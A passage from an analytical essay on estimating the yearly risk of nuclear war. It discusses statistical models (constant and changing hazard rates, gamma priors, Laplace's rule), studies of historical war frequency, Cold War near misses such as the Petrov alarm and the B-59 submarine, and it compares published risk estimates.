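| Starts at 0.15% and rises by 4% a year | 3.3% | over 99.9% |
| 2% until 1985, then none | 0% | 0% |

The last path is hard to believe for a world with nine nuclear states, and someone might also reject the others. But the reasons for rejecting any of them have to come from knowledge of arsenals, crises and governments, because the count of clear years fits all four equally well.

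The count of clear years does limit H, the total risk summed over the period. If H had been above 3, the chance of 80 clear years would have been less than 5 percent, however the risk was spread across those years. The upper bound of about 3.7 percent a year follows from this limit, and it applies only to the average over the whole period. It barely constrains the risk today. If the risk had been 1 percent a year through 2024 and 10 percent in 2025, H would be only about 0.9, well below 3.

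Gross's account is similarly hard to test. If the risk was 1 percent a year until 1995 and 2 percent from 1996 on, H is 1.1 and the chance of a clear record is 33 percent. A clear record is about 1.35 times as likely under a constant 1 percent, so it is only weak evidence against Gross's account.

### A forecast is not a coin

Even if the yearly risk of nuclear war has never changed, nobody knows what it is. Suppose someone forecasts a 5 percent chance of nuclear war this year and calculates the chance of avoiding one for a century as 0.95 to the hundredth power. This treats the forecast as a known rate, and so leaves no room to revise it after years without war.

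The gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe an unknown rate. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/b. Averaging exp(-rate × t) over all the possible rates gives the chance of getting through t years:

(b / (b + t))^a

Each clear year adds 1 to b and leaves a unchanged, so after n clear years the estimated rate falls from a/b to a/(b + n). The model is exchangeable, and with a = 1 and b = 81 it gives the same forecasts as Laplace's rule after 80 clear years.

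A forecast of 5 percent a year can be represented by a gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 20. The chance of getting through a century without war is then 20/120, or about 17 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if the risk is known to be 5 percent. After forty years without war, the estimate would fall to 1/60, or 1.7 percent a year. Five percent is a very high forecast, and the difference is smaller with a more realistic one. At 1.4 percent a year, the chance of war within a century is 76 percent if the rate is known and 58 percent under the gamma distribution with a = 1.

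The parameter a measures how confident the forecaster is about the rate. With a mean of 1 percent and a = 1, there is about a 10 percent chance that the true rate is below 0.1 percent and a 5 percent chance that it is above 3 percent. That seems, if anything, overconfident for nuclear war. The chance of getting through a century without one is 50 percent. With a = 10, the forecaster is much surer that the rate is near 1 percent, and the chance drops to 39 percent, close to the 37 percent for a known rate. The coin calculation is therefore fine when the evidence covers a much longer period than the forecast, but it is a poor guide when someone uses 80 years of evidence to predict the next 100, and even worse for the next thousand.

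For Gross's 2 percent annual risk, setting a = 1 and b = 50 raises the median from 34 years to 50 and the chance of getting through 200 years from 1.8 percent to 20 percent.

Treating the yearly risk as fixed can make this year's risk look too small. Suppose an expert gives nuclear war a 50 percent chance over a century. If the risk is the same every year, that works out to 0.7 percent a year. With a = 1, the same 50 percent estimate implies a 1 percent risk for the coming year, because the expert expects to lower the yearly estimate if the early years pass without war.

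The claim that a fixed risk ends in catastrophe still holds, because any positive rate eventually leads to a war, whether or not we know the rate. But uncertainty about the rate lengthens the wait we should expect. With a known risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of war reaches 99 percent after about 460 years. If the risk is uncertain, with a mean of 1 percent and a = 1, reaching 99 percent takes 9,900 years.

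### Uncertainty and variation

So uncertainty about the rate raises the chance of long survival. Sotos seems to claim the opposite in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, where he says that replacing his single value of P with a distribution around the same mean would shorten survival times, so his dispiriting results are a best case. That is true if P varies from holder to holder, but not if all holders share one P and we are unsure of its value.

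If one holder's P is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century is 57 percent, the average of 100 and 13 percent. If we knew that P was 1 percent, the chance would be only 37 percent.

If two holders each have a known P of 1 percent, the chance that neither sets off the catastrophe within a century is (0.99 × 0.99)^100, or 13.4 percent. If one has a P of 0 and the other 2 percent, it is 0.98^100, or 13.3 percent. Variation among holders lowers this chance slightly because they all have to avoid the catastrophe in the same world, so we multiply their chances. When we are uncertain about the risk, we instead average over two possible worlds.

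Sotos supports his remark with an extreme case of variation among holders, a person who acquires the technology in order to end civilization and so has a P of 1. One such person among 180,000 researchers raises the average P by only 1 in 180,000. If that added risk were spread evenly among the researchers, the world would have a 37 percent chance of getting through the year, but with all of it in one person the world has no chance. If we think there is a 1 in 10 chance that such a person exists, the world has a 90 percent chance of getting through the year as far as this danger is concerned.

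For biotechnology, uncertainty about P surely has the larger effect, since plausible values differ by a factor of ten or more. With P fixed at 1 in 10 million, Sotos's formula gave a median survival time of about 39 years. If 1 in 10 million is instead the mean of a gamma distribution for P with a = 1, the median is about 56 years.

His answer to the Fermi paradox is weakened more. He calculated that only about one civilization in 10^24 would be left after 80 median survival times. If P differs between civilizations, with the same spread, about 1 in 56 would be left by then, because the safest civilizations last far longer than the median. A model that gives every civilization the same P leaves out these safest ones.

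Sotos also concedes that E and P are unlikely to stay constant in any real civilization. The same is true of nuclear risk.

### Ten percent of the risk in one month

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, by which time both superpowers had thousands of warheads. He thinks October 1962, the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis, probably contained more than 10 percent of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955. One month is 0.13 percent of that period, so by his estimate the risk that month was about 80 times the average. If the average was 1 percent a year, an ordinary month carried a risk of about 0.08 percent and October 1962 carried at least 6 percent.

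Even so, Hellman uses a constant rate for his forecasts because, he argues, we have little or no idea when the next period of high risk will come. An example supports this argument. Suppose crises arrive at random, once every 50 years on average, and each has a 50 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. Although the risk is concentrated in a few years, the chance of getting through a century without nuclear war is exp(-1), or 37 percent, the same as with a steady risk of 1 percent a year. For someone who cannot predict the crises, a risk that comes in bursts is no different from a constant one with the same average.

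The argument fails if crises are becoming more or less frequent, or more or less dangerous. Not knowing when the next crisis will come justifies assuming the same risk every year only if the average risk stays constant, and we don't know whether it does. Suppose the risk is 1 percent now and there is an even chance that it will fall by 4 percent a year or rise by 4 percent a year.

- If it falls, the cumulative hazard H can never exceed 0.01/0.04, or 0.25, so the chance of *never* having a nuclear war is about 78 percent.
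- If it rises, the chance of getting through even one century is close to zero.

The average chance of getting through the century is 39 percent, compared with 37 percent for a constant risk, so Hellman's simplification barely changes the result over that period. Over a thousand years, the average is still 39 percent, while the constant model gives about 1 in 23,000. This gap is a problem for Hellman's argument because he uses the constant rate to decide between Schlesinger and McNamara, who were arguing about perpetuity.

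Trends can matter sooner than that. Gross believes that the risk doubled in about thirty years. If it keeps doubling every thirty years from 2 percent a year, his half-life of 34 years falls to about 25. If it halves every thirty years instead, the half-life is about 70 years, and there is a 42 percent chance that the war never happens.

McNamara's side can reply that disaster is eventually certain as long as the risk stays above some minimum, even if it is not constant. If the risk falls by 4 percent a year but levels off at 0.1 percent, because people will always make some mistakes, the chance of war reaches 50 percent after about 525 years and keeps rising. This version of the fixed-risk argument is much more convincing, but it still rests on an assumption about the distant future. A government might abolish its weapons or find ways to make mistakes with them harmless, and nobody can say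 whether nuclear weapons will exist in 2500 or what institutions would control them.

### Testing a constant rate on ordinary wars

Ordinary wars are a better test of whether rates change, because there have been many of them. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that wars break out at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a *power law*. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on the 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003.

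A power law makes extreme cases far more common than most people expect. Clauset illustrates this with an imaginary country where heights follow a power law but have the same average as in the United States. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in a line would see a great many tiny ones and might conclude that giants had died out. Clauset estimates that, for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, raising the minimum death toll tenfold makes wars only about 3.4 times rarer. A few decades of small wars are therefore weak evidence that large ones have become less likely.

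New wars began once every 1.91 years on average, and Clauset could not distinguish their timing or sizes from what Richardson's model predicts. If the model is right, there is a 43 percent chance in any century of a war that kills at least as many soldiers as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million battle deaths. This figure covers wars fought with any weapons, so it is not an estimate for nuclear war, and only one war in the data was that large. Still, it suggests that the statistics do not support calling another world war unthinkable.

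The main challenge to the model is the "long peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the decades after 1945. Steven Pinker treats it as part of a much longer decline in violence. Clauset counted the wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the deadliest quarter of his list. Ten of these began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years on average, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

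To see whether chance could explain this, he kept the date of each war, gave it a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95, and repeated this many times. In 62 percent of these simulated histories, at least one 64-year stretch had five or fewer large wars. The long peace would therefore be fairly ordinary even if the risk of large wars had not changed.

That test favors a constant rate because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons made large wars rarer has a reason to look specifically at the years after 1945. With 24 large wars in 181 years, a given 64-year stretch should contain about 8.5 of them at a constant rate, and the chance of five or fewer is roughly 15 percent. That is stronger evidence of a decline than the 62 percent from the earlier test, but still far from proof.

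The long peace also looks less impressive next to the nineteenth century. Nine large wars began in the 91 years before 1914, about one every ten years, which is not much more often than after 1940. The long peace stands out mostly because the years between 1914 and 1940 were extraordinarily violent.

Clauset estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically significant. A statement from the University of Colorado Boulder (2018) gives his range as 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. He concludes that any change in the process that produces wars "cannot have been a dramatic shift", but he acknowledges that the sample is small and the test has little power. The frequency of large wars fell by half from the period before 1940 to the period after it, and the test did not detect this as a change,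 though most people would consider a halving of nuclear risk a great achievement.

He is also puzzled by his own result. The number of states, the population and the weapons have all changed enormously since 1823, and it is hard to see why the rate of war should have stayed the same. One explanation he offers is that trends have canceled each other out, with war becoming rarer in Europe and more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. In that case the constant rate for the world would be a coincidence, and we would have no reason to expect it to continue.

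### Cirillo and Taleb against Pinker

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) went back two thousand years and collected 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people. They included mass killings by dictators such as Stalin to make their data comparable with Pinker's. Conflicts with at least five million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. They infer that about sixty years without such a conflict cannot show that the danger has declined. At a constant rate of one every 93 years, the chance of sixty years without one is 52 percent.

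Their abstract puts this more strongly, calling the results "at variance" with the long peace. In the body of the paper they say the data are neither for nor against a structural change, which seems the fairer reading. Cirillo's later claim in *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically" goes too far. If such conflicts had come every 20 years on average, there would have been only a 5 percent chance of sixty years without one, so a quiet period that long is evidence against a high rate.

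Cirillo and Taleb also find that large wars over the last 500 years fit a constant rate. The fit looks worse over the full two thousand years. For conflicts with at least half a million deaths, the average gap is 24 years and the typical deviation is 35 years, compared with about 17 if the rate were constant. The extra irregularity could mean that the rate has changed, or that historians have lost track of many ancient wars. Cirillo and Taleb think missing records better explain the apparent increase in conflicts over time, but they also find it implausible that historians missed wars with a million or more deaths in Europe, Asia and Africa.

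Cirillo and Taleb disagree with Pinker partly over what to count. Pinker adjusts deaths for the size of the world's population. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed about 13 million people and the Second World War about 73 million. Scaled to the population of 2015, those figures become about 390 million and 230 million. This adjustment makes the past look much more violent. The 13 million estimate is also doubtful, because it relies on tax censuses that may have missed people because the tax collectors had gone.

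Pinker's adjustment for world population helps show how likely an average person was to die in a war, but it is less useful for finding out whether wars of a given size have become rarer. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. The adjustment also strengthens the evidence for a decline. On the adjusted scale, conflicts with at least five million deaths came about every 35 years, so at a fixed yearly risk, sixty years without one would have had an 18 percent chance, compared with 52 percent on the unadjusted scale. Even with the adjusted data, Cirillo and Taleb find no statistically reliable decline.

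### Looking for the date of a change

Other researchers ask when the pattern of war deaths changed. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used methods designed for data with a few enormous values and found changes at around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars. *Pi-Change* (2026) describes a newer method that puts the breaks at 1913 and 1946 and supports the idea of a long peace. However, its users specified in advance that changes were likely near 1914 and 1939, so two breaks around the world wars are unsurprising. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) gives 1950 as its best estimate for the change, with 1939 and 1965 also likely.

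These results conflict with Clauset's less than they seem to. He tested whether a constant process could have produced a peace as long as the one after 1945, and found that it could. The searches for a break instead identify the dates that best divide the data, and they are more sensitive to a violent interlude such as 1914 to 1945. The measures also differ, since *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) examines the risk of dying in battle, while most of the earlier studies examined the sizes of wars.

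A constant nuclear risk is compatible with a change around 1950, because nearly all of the nuclear record comes after it. Fagan and colleagues report another break, around 1994, that is harder to reconcile with a constant risk. If the pattern of conventional war changed when the Cold War ended, the risk of nuclear war may well have changed too, since a conventional war is one of the most likely ways for a nuclear war to begin.

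The political scientist Bear Braumoeller offers a reason why the rate might change in steps. According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, he found that war has not disappeared. He also found that international orders, such as the Western liberal order after 1945, reduce conflict among their members for a while but make war between rival orders more likely, as in the confrontation between the Western and Soviet blocs. If he is right, the risk depends on which orders exist and on the relations between them, and the clear years of the Cold War may be a poor guide to the risk after one of its two orders collapsed.

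## What do near misses add?

Counting the years without nuclear war cannot show when the risk was high, so some analysts have turned to near misses. These seem to offer a much larger sample, with dozens of cases since 1945, but they help to estimate the risk only if someone can judge how close each one came to nuclear war.

### A coin on its edge

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss, in which heads means a nuclear war. He counts 66 tails in a row starting in 1955. If every toss had immediately landed flat on tails, we would have good reason to think the coin was heavily weighted. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, we should be less confident of that. Hellman thinks it teetered in 1962 and wobbled on many other occasions.

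He uses this extra information by borrowing *probabilistic risk assessment* from engineering. The analyst breaks a catastrophe into a chain of steps, estimates the chance of each step given the one before, and multiplies these chances together. The early steps may have happened often enough for the analyst to count them, even if nobody has seen the last one.

Hellman's example is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Before July 2000 it had never had a fatal accident, so by a count of crashes it was the safest airliner in the world. Then a tire struck debris on a runway and burst, rupturing a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde tires had already been failing between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Data from other aircraft could have given rough figures for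 how often leaking fuel ignites and how often such a fire causes a crash. Hellman thinks an analyst who multiplied these figures might well have had the fleet grounded before the accident.

The example looks clearer in hindsight than it would have in 1999. Concordes had also lost parts of their rudders in flight and landed safely, and a 1998 review of the engines found 152 problems, 55 of them "significant risks". The day before the accident, Air France had found cracked wings on four of its six Concordes. An analyst would have had several possible chains of events to worry about, most of which never led to a death.

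For nuclear war, the later steps are much harder to estimate, because there are no similar worlds to take data from. Hellman suggests using failures of deterrence before 1945, such as the outbreak of the First World War, and war games that ended badly. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 war game, the American secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff played using real war plans. The American side fired a few nuclear weapons to shock the Soviet side into a cease-fire, and the Soviet side responded with an enormous salvo. The game is evidence that limited nuclear strikes may not stay limited, but it is poor evidence for how often they would escalate, since the players faced no real consequences and the results of most such games are secret.

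### Between 10 percent and 0.1 percent

Hellman reaches his estimate of 1 percent a year by ruling out higher and lower figures, not by working through a full chain of this kind. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of 66 years without nuclear war would be about 1 in 1,000, so 10 percent is too high. At 0.1 percent a year, he argues, current policies could continue for roughly a thousand years before they became likely to destroy civilization. At a rate of one crisis as bad as Cuba every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in that time. He thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war, so he concludes that 0.1 percent is too low. That leaves 1 percent as the order of magnitude, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

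The upper bound is sound and even generous, since any fixed annual risk above about 4.4 percent would have made the chance of 66 years without nuclear war less than 5 percent. The lower bound is much weaker. A risk of 0.1 percent a year implies a 63 percent chance of at least one nuclear war in a thousand years. Someone who puts the annual risk at 0.1 percent can therefore agree with Hellman that one of the fifteen crises would probably end in war.

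If a major crisis occurs once every 66 years and there is no other source of risk, a 0.1 percent annual chance of nuclear war corresponds to a 6.6 percent chance per crisis. A lower bound that rules out 0.1 percent therefore depends on judging that the Cuban crisis had more than about a 1 in 15 chance of ending in nuclear war. That judgment may well be right, but it has to come from the history of the crisis.

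Lesser crises would add to the total, by an amount that depends on how dangerous each one is. Hellman and Cerf include Hellman's guess that about a hundred crises on the scale of the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia would occur per thousand years. Even the frequency of major crises is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for a single crisis in 66 years runs from one every 12 years to one every 2,600.

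The final figure also depends on the bounds. On a logarithmic scale, 1 percent is the midpoint between 0.1 and 10 percent. If the upper bound falls to 4.4 percent, the midpoint falls to about 0.7 percent, a small change for an estimate meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. If the lower bound also fell to 0.01 percent, the change would be larger, with a midpoint of about 0.2 percent.

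### Cerf's reasons for leaving out the numbers

In their exchange, Hellman and Cerf agree that the risk is unacceptable. Cerf's main argument against needing a number is that there are already too many examples of "sheer luck." He also worries that people can twist numbers, and says that mathematical arguments confuse many people and that a vivid comparison will convince more of them. If a study did produce an alarmingly high number, he expects that some people would dispute it or find it unintuitive.

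Hellman answers that both sides have to justify their positions when the risk is stated as a number. If someone thinks 0.1 percent a year is acceptable, the public can decide whether it agrees. He asks those who reject both approaches what evidence they have that the risk is acceptable. He also asks whether it is responsible to bet humanity's existence on a strategy whose chance of failure is unknown.

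Cerf is right that a precise probability will not settle a dispute about how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. But calling an escape "sheer luck" is already an estimate, because it implies a substantial chance of disaster. One of his examples is the January 2018 message that told people in Hawaii to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. It was a false alarm, and no government reacted in a way that an adversary might have misread. Whether this outcome was lucky depends on how likely such a reaction was, and Cerf would rather not put a number on that kind of question.

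### Three incidents

Three cases show what such judgments involve.

On October 27, 1962, Valentin Savitsky, the captain of the submarine B-59, reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, Savitsky was under severe physical and psychological strain and mistook the Americans' practice depth charges for real ones. Hellman thinks it "not unreasonable" to put the chance that the crew would have used the torpedo at around 25 percent, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use it.

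The evidence for the 25 percent estimate is weak. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes two conflicting accounts of the incident. In one, published in 2002, Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied and Vasili Arkhipov refused to allow the launch. In the other, from 2007, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine was never close to launching a nuclear weapon. If the second account is right, 25 percent is far too high. Even if the crew had fired, Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have had to decide how to respond, though with much less room to back down.

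**The satellite alarm, September 26, 1983.** Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in charge of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when its satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people, and the Soviet leadership feared an American first strike. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he had no hard evidence for this. He later explained that the system had been running for only a few months and that it made no sense for the United States to attack with just five missiles. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". Soviet investigators later found that sunlight had set off the satellites' sensors.

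Lundgren, who takes this account from press interviews and histories, says that Petrov broke standard procedure. He estimates a 40 percent chance of nuclear war if Petrov had passed the alarm on as real. Nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have responded. They might have waited for confirmation from ground radars, or they might have feared losing their missiles if they waited. Hellman's list of Cold War dangers includes the airliner and a NATO exercise two months later but omits the satellite alarm.

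In June 1999, as NATO peacekeepers entered Kosovo, the American general Wesley Clark gave the British general Mike Jackson an order that Jackson feared would lead to fighting with Russian troops at Pristina airport. According to both men, Jackson replied, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Clark wrote that he wanted to avoid having to shoot down Russian transport aircraft later and expected the Russians to back down if NATO showed determination.

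Hellman suggests a rough 50 percent chance that a general in Jackson's position would have obeyed, since one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking. He says that further steps need their own estimates. If, purely for illustration, there was a 1 in 10 chance that obeying would lead to fighting, and the same chance that the fighting would grow into a major crisis and that the crisis would end in nuclear war, the overall chance of nuclear war would be 1 in 2,000. A frightening incident can therefore contribute little to the total risk.

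### Luck or safeguards?

People who have studied many such cases disagree about what they show. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals averted disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol and political guidance. By contrast, Baum and colleagues summarize Bruno Tertrais's *"On The Brink"—Really?* (2017) as arguing that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin, in *How Dangerous?* (2020), makes an exception for the Cuban missile crisis but says there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since then.

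Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), written by Luisa Rodriguez, gives some support to the sceptics. Rodriguez noticed that in accounts of false alarms, officers tend to check other warning systems, find no sign of an attack and dismiss the alarm. In one false alarm in 1960, a new radar reported Soviet missiles with "99.9% certainty" because it had detected the rising moon. If such checks stopped most of the alarms, the alarms are evidence that the checks work, though Rodriguez calls this evidence very weak.

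The alarm of November 9, 1979 fits both readings. A simulated Soviet attack had entered the live American warning system. At three in the morning, an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 incoming missiles, then called again to report 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, the aide reported that the other warning systems showed nothing. Sceptics can say that the cross-check worked, and alarmed readers can reply that it worked only just before the planned call, although Carter could still have waited for confirmation after it.

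One way to separate luck from safeguards is to ask what would have happened with someone else in the same post. The Soviet rule that several officers had to agree to use the torpedo was a safeguard that would have applied whoever was on board, but Arkhipov's presence among those officers may have been luck. In 1979, any competent staff would probably have compared the warning systems. Petrov's case is the hardest for the sceptics because, by Lundgren's account, the procedure called for him to pass the alarm on, and another officer might have done so.

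### Sixty incidents

Baum and colleagues compiled what may be the largest list of near misses, with 60 incidents between 1945 and early 2018, ranging from wars and crises to computer faults and attempts by terrorists to get a bomb. They argue that the yearly rate of nuclear war is probably higher than the one war in 72 years suggests, because some of these incidents might have gone differently. But a simple calculation shows that the number of incidents does not support this.

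Sixty incidents in about 72 years is 0.83 a year. None of them became a nuclear war, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 62 chance of doing so.

60/72 × 1/62 ≈ 1.3 percent a year

If we ignore the incidents and apply the rule to 72 clear years, we get 1 in 74, which is also about 1.3 percent. The list has made no difference. (One of the 60 entries is the Second World War itself, but removing it does not change the result.)

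If historians discovered another 60 incidents, the number per year would double, but the estimated chance that any one of them escalates would fall to 1 in 122, because a longer record of near misses without war suggests that near misses rarely lead to war. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4 percent per year. In general, with *k* incidents in *n* years, the estimate is *k*/*n* times 1/(*k* + 2), which is close to 1/*n* when *k* is large.

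This matters because the list is certainly incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that secrecy makes the known close calls a biased sample as well as too small a one, and suggests that a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk. It could if every incident carried some known minimum danger. Without such a minimum, each newly discovered incident makes the others look less dangerous.

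The list does limit how dangerous the incidents can have been on average. If each of the 60 had a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been only about 5 percent. Lundgren cites Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, who listed 20 mishaps and guessed that there were as many again on the Soviet side. Phillips thought that each might have had a 1 percent or even a 10 percent chance of starting a war. At 1 percent each, the chance of avoiding war in all 40 is 67 percent. At 10 percent each, it is 1.5 percent, so the higher guess is hard to believe as an average.

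Near misses can be very informative when we can measure how near they were. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of estimates of catastrophic risk, gives the example of asteroids that pass close to the Earth. The Earth fills a hundredth of the area of a circle drawn around it that is ten times as wide, so an asteroid that crosses the circle at random has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the Earth, ignoring gravity. If astronomers counted 40 crossings in a century, they could estimate the risk of a hit at 0.4 percent a year, even if they had never seen one.

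The figure of 1 in 100 comes from geometry, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for nuclear near misses. The chance that a false alarm leads to war has to be estimated from judgments about how officers and leaders would have behaved. Because experts disagree about those judgments, Baum and colleagues declined to make them for their list of incidents and did not estimate the probability of war. They used the incidents to map 14 ways a nuclear war could start. This map can show a government where to intervene even if nobody knows the total risk. For instance, better training reduces false alarms caused by human error, but not those caused by a faulty computer chip.

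### Kennedy's odds and Bundy's

The Cuban crisis is the only near miss for which several participants gave figures. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, reported that the president put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If the world has one such crisis every 66 years and each has that chance of ending in nuclear war, the risk from these crises alone is between 0.5 and 0.8 percent a year. An estimate based on this one near miss is therefore at least half of Hellman's 1 percent and well above his lower bound.

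But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, which works out to about 0.015 percent a year. Douglas Dillon, who also took part in the White House meetings, said he and others "didn't think there was any real risk" of one. Using Bundy's figure instead of Kennedy's lowers the estimate by a factor of 33 to 50, a far larger change than adding incidents to the list would make.

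Even Kennedy may have been too optimistic. Graves (2019) points out in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* that he died without learning that the Soviet forces on Cuba already had battlefield nuclear warheads. The crisis ended less than 48 hours before a planned American invasion, whose planners had assumed that the island had no such weapons. McNamara later said that the invading troops would almost surely have met nuclear fire. On the same day as the submarine incident, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union. Fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to escort it home, and only the pilots' discipline kept those missiles from being fired.

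Other evidence favors a lower figure. Kennedy spoke of the odds of war, and a war over Cuba might not have become nuclear. Lundgren reports that Kennedy also gave different odds on different days. Kennedy was also partly predicting his own choices. He and his advisers had agreed to attack any Soviet missile site that shot down a U-2, but when one did, on October 27, he held back. If he was determined to avoid war, odds of a third to a half may overstate the danger.

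The peaceful outcome is also evidence about how dangerous the crisis was. Suppose we give equal weight to Kennedy's figure (42 percent, the middle of his range) and Bundy's 1 percent, for an average of about 21 percent. Peace was more likely if Bundy was right, so the peaceful outcome lowers the weight on Kennedy's figure from 50 to 37 percent and the average to about 16 percent. Lundgren starts from the same average but allows the true chance to lie anywhere between zero and one half, and his estimate drops to 11.5 percent. He then treats all the other Cold War crises together as equal in danger to a second Cuba. Since they also passed without nuclear war, his estimate falls to 7.5 percent for each of the two, or about 14 percent for both. Spread over 66 years, that is roughly 0.2 percent a year.

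### How much one alarm can matter

Lundgren's total is much higher because he also includes wars that start by mistake and conventional wars that turn nuclear. He puts the chance of a nuclear war in the first 66 years of the nuclear age at 61 percent, or about 1.4 percent a year. He assigns all of this risk to the 44 years of the Cold War, which raises the annual figure for those years to 2.1 percent.

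His treatment of mishaps shows how to turn near misses into a probability. An ordinary mishap counts as one unit of risk during a crisis and half a unit outside one. A false warning of a missile attack counts as five, because leaders would have had fifteen minutes or less to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles arrived. The total for both sides is 100 units. By his reading, one mishap was mistaken for an attack, which gives each unit a 1.4 percent chance of such a mistake. He then multiplies by his own estimates of how likely a mistake was to lead to war, which for false missile warnings range from 13 to 76 percent.

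The one mistake in Lundgren's count is Petrov's alarm. Without it, his estimate of the chance of a nuclear war by mishap during the Cold War falls from 35 percent to 15 percent, and his combined estimate for mishaps and crises falls from 44 percent to about 27 percent. Petrov did not mistake the alarm for an attack, but Lundgren attributes the mistake to the Soviet command, which had set up an error-prone system and expected its officers to pass such alarms on. That reading is defensible, but someone who thinks Petrov was simply doing his job can cite the same incident as a safeguard that worked.

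Lundgren tested his other assumptions by halving or doubling ten of them. The chance of a nuclear war over the 66 years ranges from 16 percent when he sets all ten optimistically to 95 percent when he sets them all pessimistically.

### Comparing the published estimates

In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a model of one route to nuclear war, *inadvertent* war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for a real attack and fires first, believing it is retaliating. As Baum and colleagues describe it, the model multiplies the yearly number of false alarms by the chance that American officers pass an alarm up to a second conference, the chance that it then goes to a third, which briefs the president, and the chance that the third ends in a decision to launch. It distinguishes alarms during a crisis from alarms in calm periods, and equipment faults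 from nuclear terrorism. The median estimate of the probability of such a war is 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. Graves points out that the rate cannot have been a constant 7 percent, since the chance of avoiding war for 70 years would then have been less than 1 percent.

Hellman's earlier estimate, from 2008, also multiplied the probabilities of successive steps. He estimated that events that could lead to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis occur at a rate of 6 percent a year, and that one in three of them does lead to such a crisis. He put the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, and used the same range for the chance that this leads to full-scale war. Together, these numbers give a 0.02 to 0.5 percent chance of full-scale war a year. Baum and colleagues object that his first two numbers rest on only three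 possible starting events, and that slightly different luck could have produced one or five. Hellman has since said that he used conservative estimates in 2008 to avoid appearing alarmist. The increase to 1 percent in his later estimate therefore reflects partly a change in his approach and partly the wider range of routes to war it covers.

Graves uses only two incidents, the Cuban missile crisis and the 1983 alarm. Since one further incident occurred in the 57 years after 1962, he estimates an average of 57 years between incidents. He gives each incident a chance of nuclear war centered on about 44 percent. He reports an 11 percent chance of nuclear war in the next 40 years, or about 0.3 percent a year. His inputs seem to imply a higher risk, since 44 percent divided by 57 years is about 0.8 percent a year, or 27 percent over 40 years.

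Rethink Priorities combines historical evidence with surveys and forecasts. Participants in a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks gave answers equivalent to annual probabilities of 0.39 percent for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people, 0.12 percent for a billion, and 0.011 percent for extinction. In 2015, the median estimate among 50 national security experts was about a 4.7 percent chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia within 20 years. In 2018, Good Judgment's "superforecasters", people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave a 1 percent chance that a state would kill anyone with a nuclear weapon before 2021.

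| Estimate | Method | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Product of four steps | Full-scale US–Russia war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, 2021 | Upper and lower bounds | Major nuclear war | About 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013 | Steps from false alarm to launch | US–Russia war by mistake | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Lundgren, 2013 | Bayesian model of three routes | Nuclear war in the first 66 years | 1.4% |
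| Graves, 2019 | Two incidents | Nuclear war in the next 40 years | 0.3% |
| Risk survey, 2008 | Expert opinion | Nuclear wars that kill a million or more by 2100 | 0.39% |
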